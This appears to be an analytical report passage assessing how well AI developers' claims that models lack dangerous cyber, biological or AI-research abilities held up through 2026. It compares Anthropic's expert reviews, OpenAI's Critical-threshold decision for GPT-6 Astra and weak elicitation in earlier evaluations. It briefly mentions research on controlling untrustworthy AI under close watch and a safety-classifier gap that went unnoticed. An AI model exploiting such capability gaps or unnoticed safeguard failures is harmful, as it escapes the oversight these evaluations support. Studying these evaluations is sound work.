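One advantage of Anthropic's approach is that an expert can follow up on a vague answer and notice a flaw that a fixed scoring program would miss. Another is that a conversation, unlike a quiz, has no top score for a model to reach. The weaknesses the experts found in Mythos 5.1, including poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas, are also closely related to the ability in question, because a model that does well at everything except judgement cannot replace a leading specialist.

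But the threshold describes a well-resourced team, which may not need the model to replace a whole specialist. If the team already has someone with good judgement, it might need the model only for speed and breadth, which the experts who tested Opus 4.6 considered its strengths. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had a limited understanding of who the likely attackers are and what they lack, partly because it could not access restricted information. Without that knowledge, it cannot be sure that attackers would need the skill the model lacks.

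On the five-grade scale used in the review of DeepMind's safety case, this evidence gives moderate support to the narrow claim that the experts could not get specialist-level help from the model, and weak support to the strong claim that no well-resourced team could. The outside reviewers could still reasonably accept Anthropic's conclusion, because a claim that was already likely does not need strong evidence. That reasoning becomes harder to rely on with each more capable model.

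### OpenAI's opposite decision

In September, OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so had the dangerous ability, which makes the decision a useful comparison with claims that a model lacks one.

The AI Security Institute's later tests support that judgement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on the institute's hardest simulated network, which implies a success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. Elicitation is not a concern, because a poor scaffold cannot produce a success. The evidence is weaker on construct validity and transfer, because the institute tested the model on one network that no security team was defending, while the threshold requires success against many well-defended systems.

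Those gaps would damage a claim that a model lacks the ability, but they matter less here. If OpenAI has overestimated Astra, it will maintain unnecessary safeguards, whereas a developer that wrongly concludes a model lacks the ability may release it without safeguards it needs. Evidence good enough to justify OpenAI's decision may therefore be too weak to justify treating a model as lacking the ability.

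OpenAI had been less careful in 2025, when it argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities partly on the grounds that they could not solve enough professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as dangerous.

### Whether inability arguments failed on schedule

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted in Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a model could not do dangerous things while people watched it closely.

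Many arguments that a model lacked a dangerous ability were already weak then, because developers rarely explained why their results implied safety. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three biology tests and was close to saturating a fourth. It described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that they could not already do so. Google DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance.

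Elicitation was also poor. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Anthropic obtained 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of another research benchmark, although METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the previous version of the model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why.

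By this standard, Anthropic's reporting in 2026 was a clear improvement. It published the survey's first answers and the final count, disclosed that it had moved a threshold, and admitted when it could no longer confidently rule out an ability.

| What developers claimed leading models could not do | Position in December 2026 | Basis for that position |
|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems | Dropped by OpenAI for Astra | OpenAI's own assessment, with later support from outside tests |
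| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Dropped by Anthropic for several models | Anthropic no longer rules the ability out |
| Help to double the pace of AI development | Dropped by Anthropic | Forecasts that are mostly unpublished |
| Replace all of a company's AI researchers | Survives for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's assessment of the model |
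| Replace the specialised expertise behind a new chemical or biological weapon | Survives for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Mostly expert judgement |

Shlegeris was right about the direction, but most of these claims lasted longer than he expected, and two of the five still stand. Anthropic began to treat a model as possibly able to help with known biological weapons in 2025, within the year he allowed. OpenAI did not declare that a model met its Critical cyber threshold until September 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

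The surviving claims are that a model cannot match the best specialists in the world. That is the highest bar, so the claims may well be true, but they are also the hardest to refute. No automated test has a pass mark for matching those specialists, and a developer can always find some respect in which a model's judgement is worse than theirs. To make such a claim testable, the developer has to say in advance what evidence would change the experts' minds.

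Where developers have dropped an inability claim, safety depends on safeguards, which can fail without anyone noticing. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that month that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, whereas the gap would not have affected a sound inability claim.
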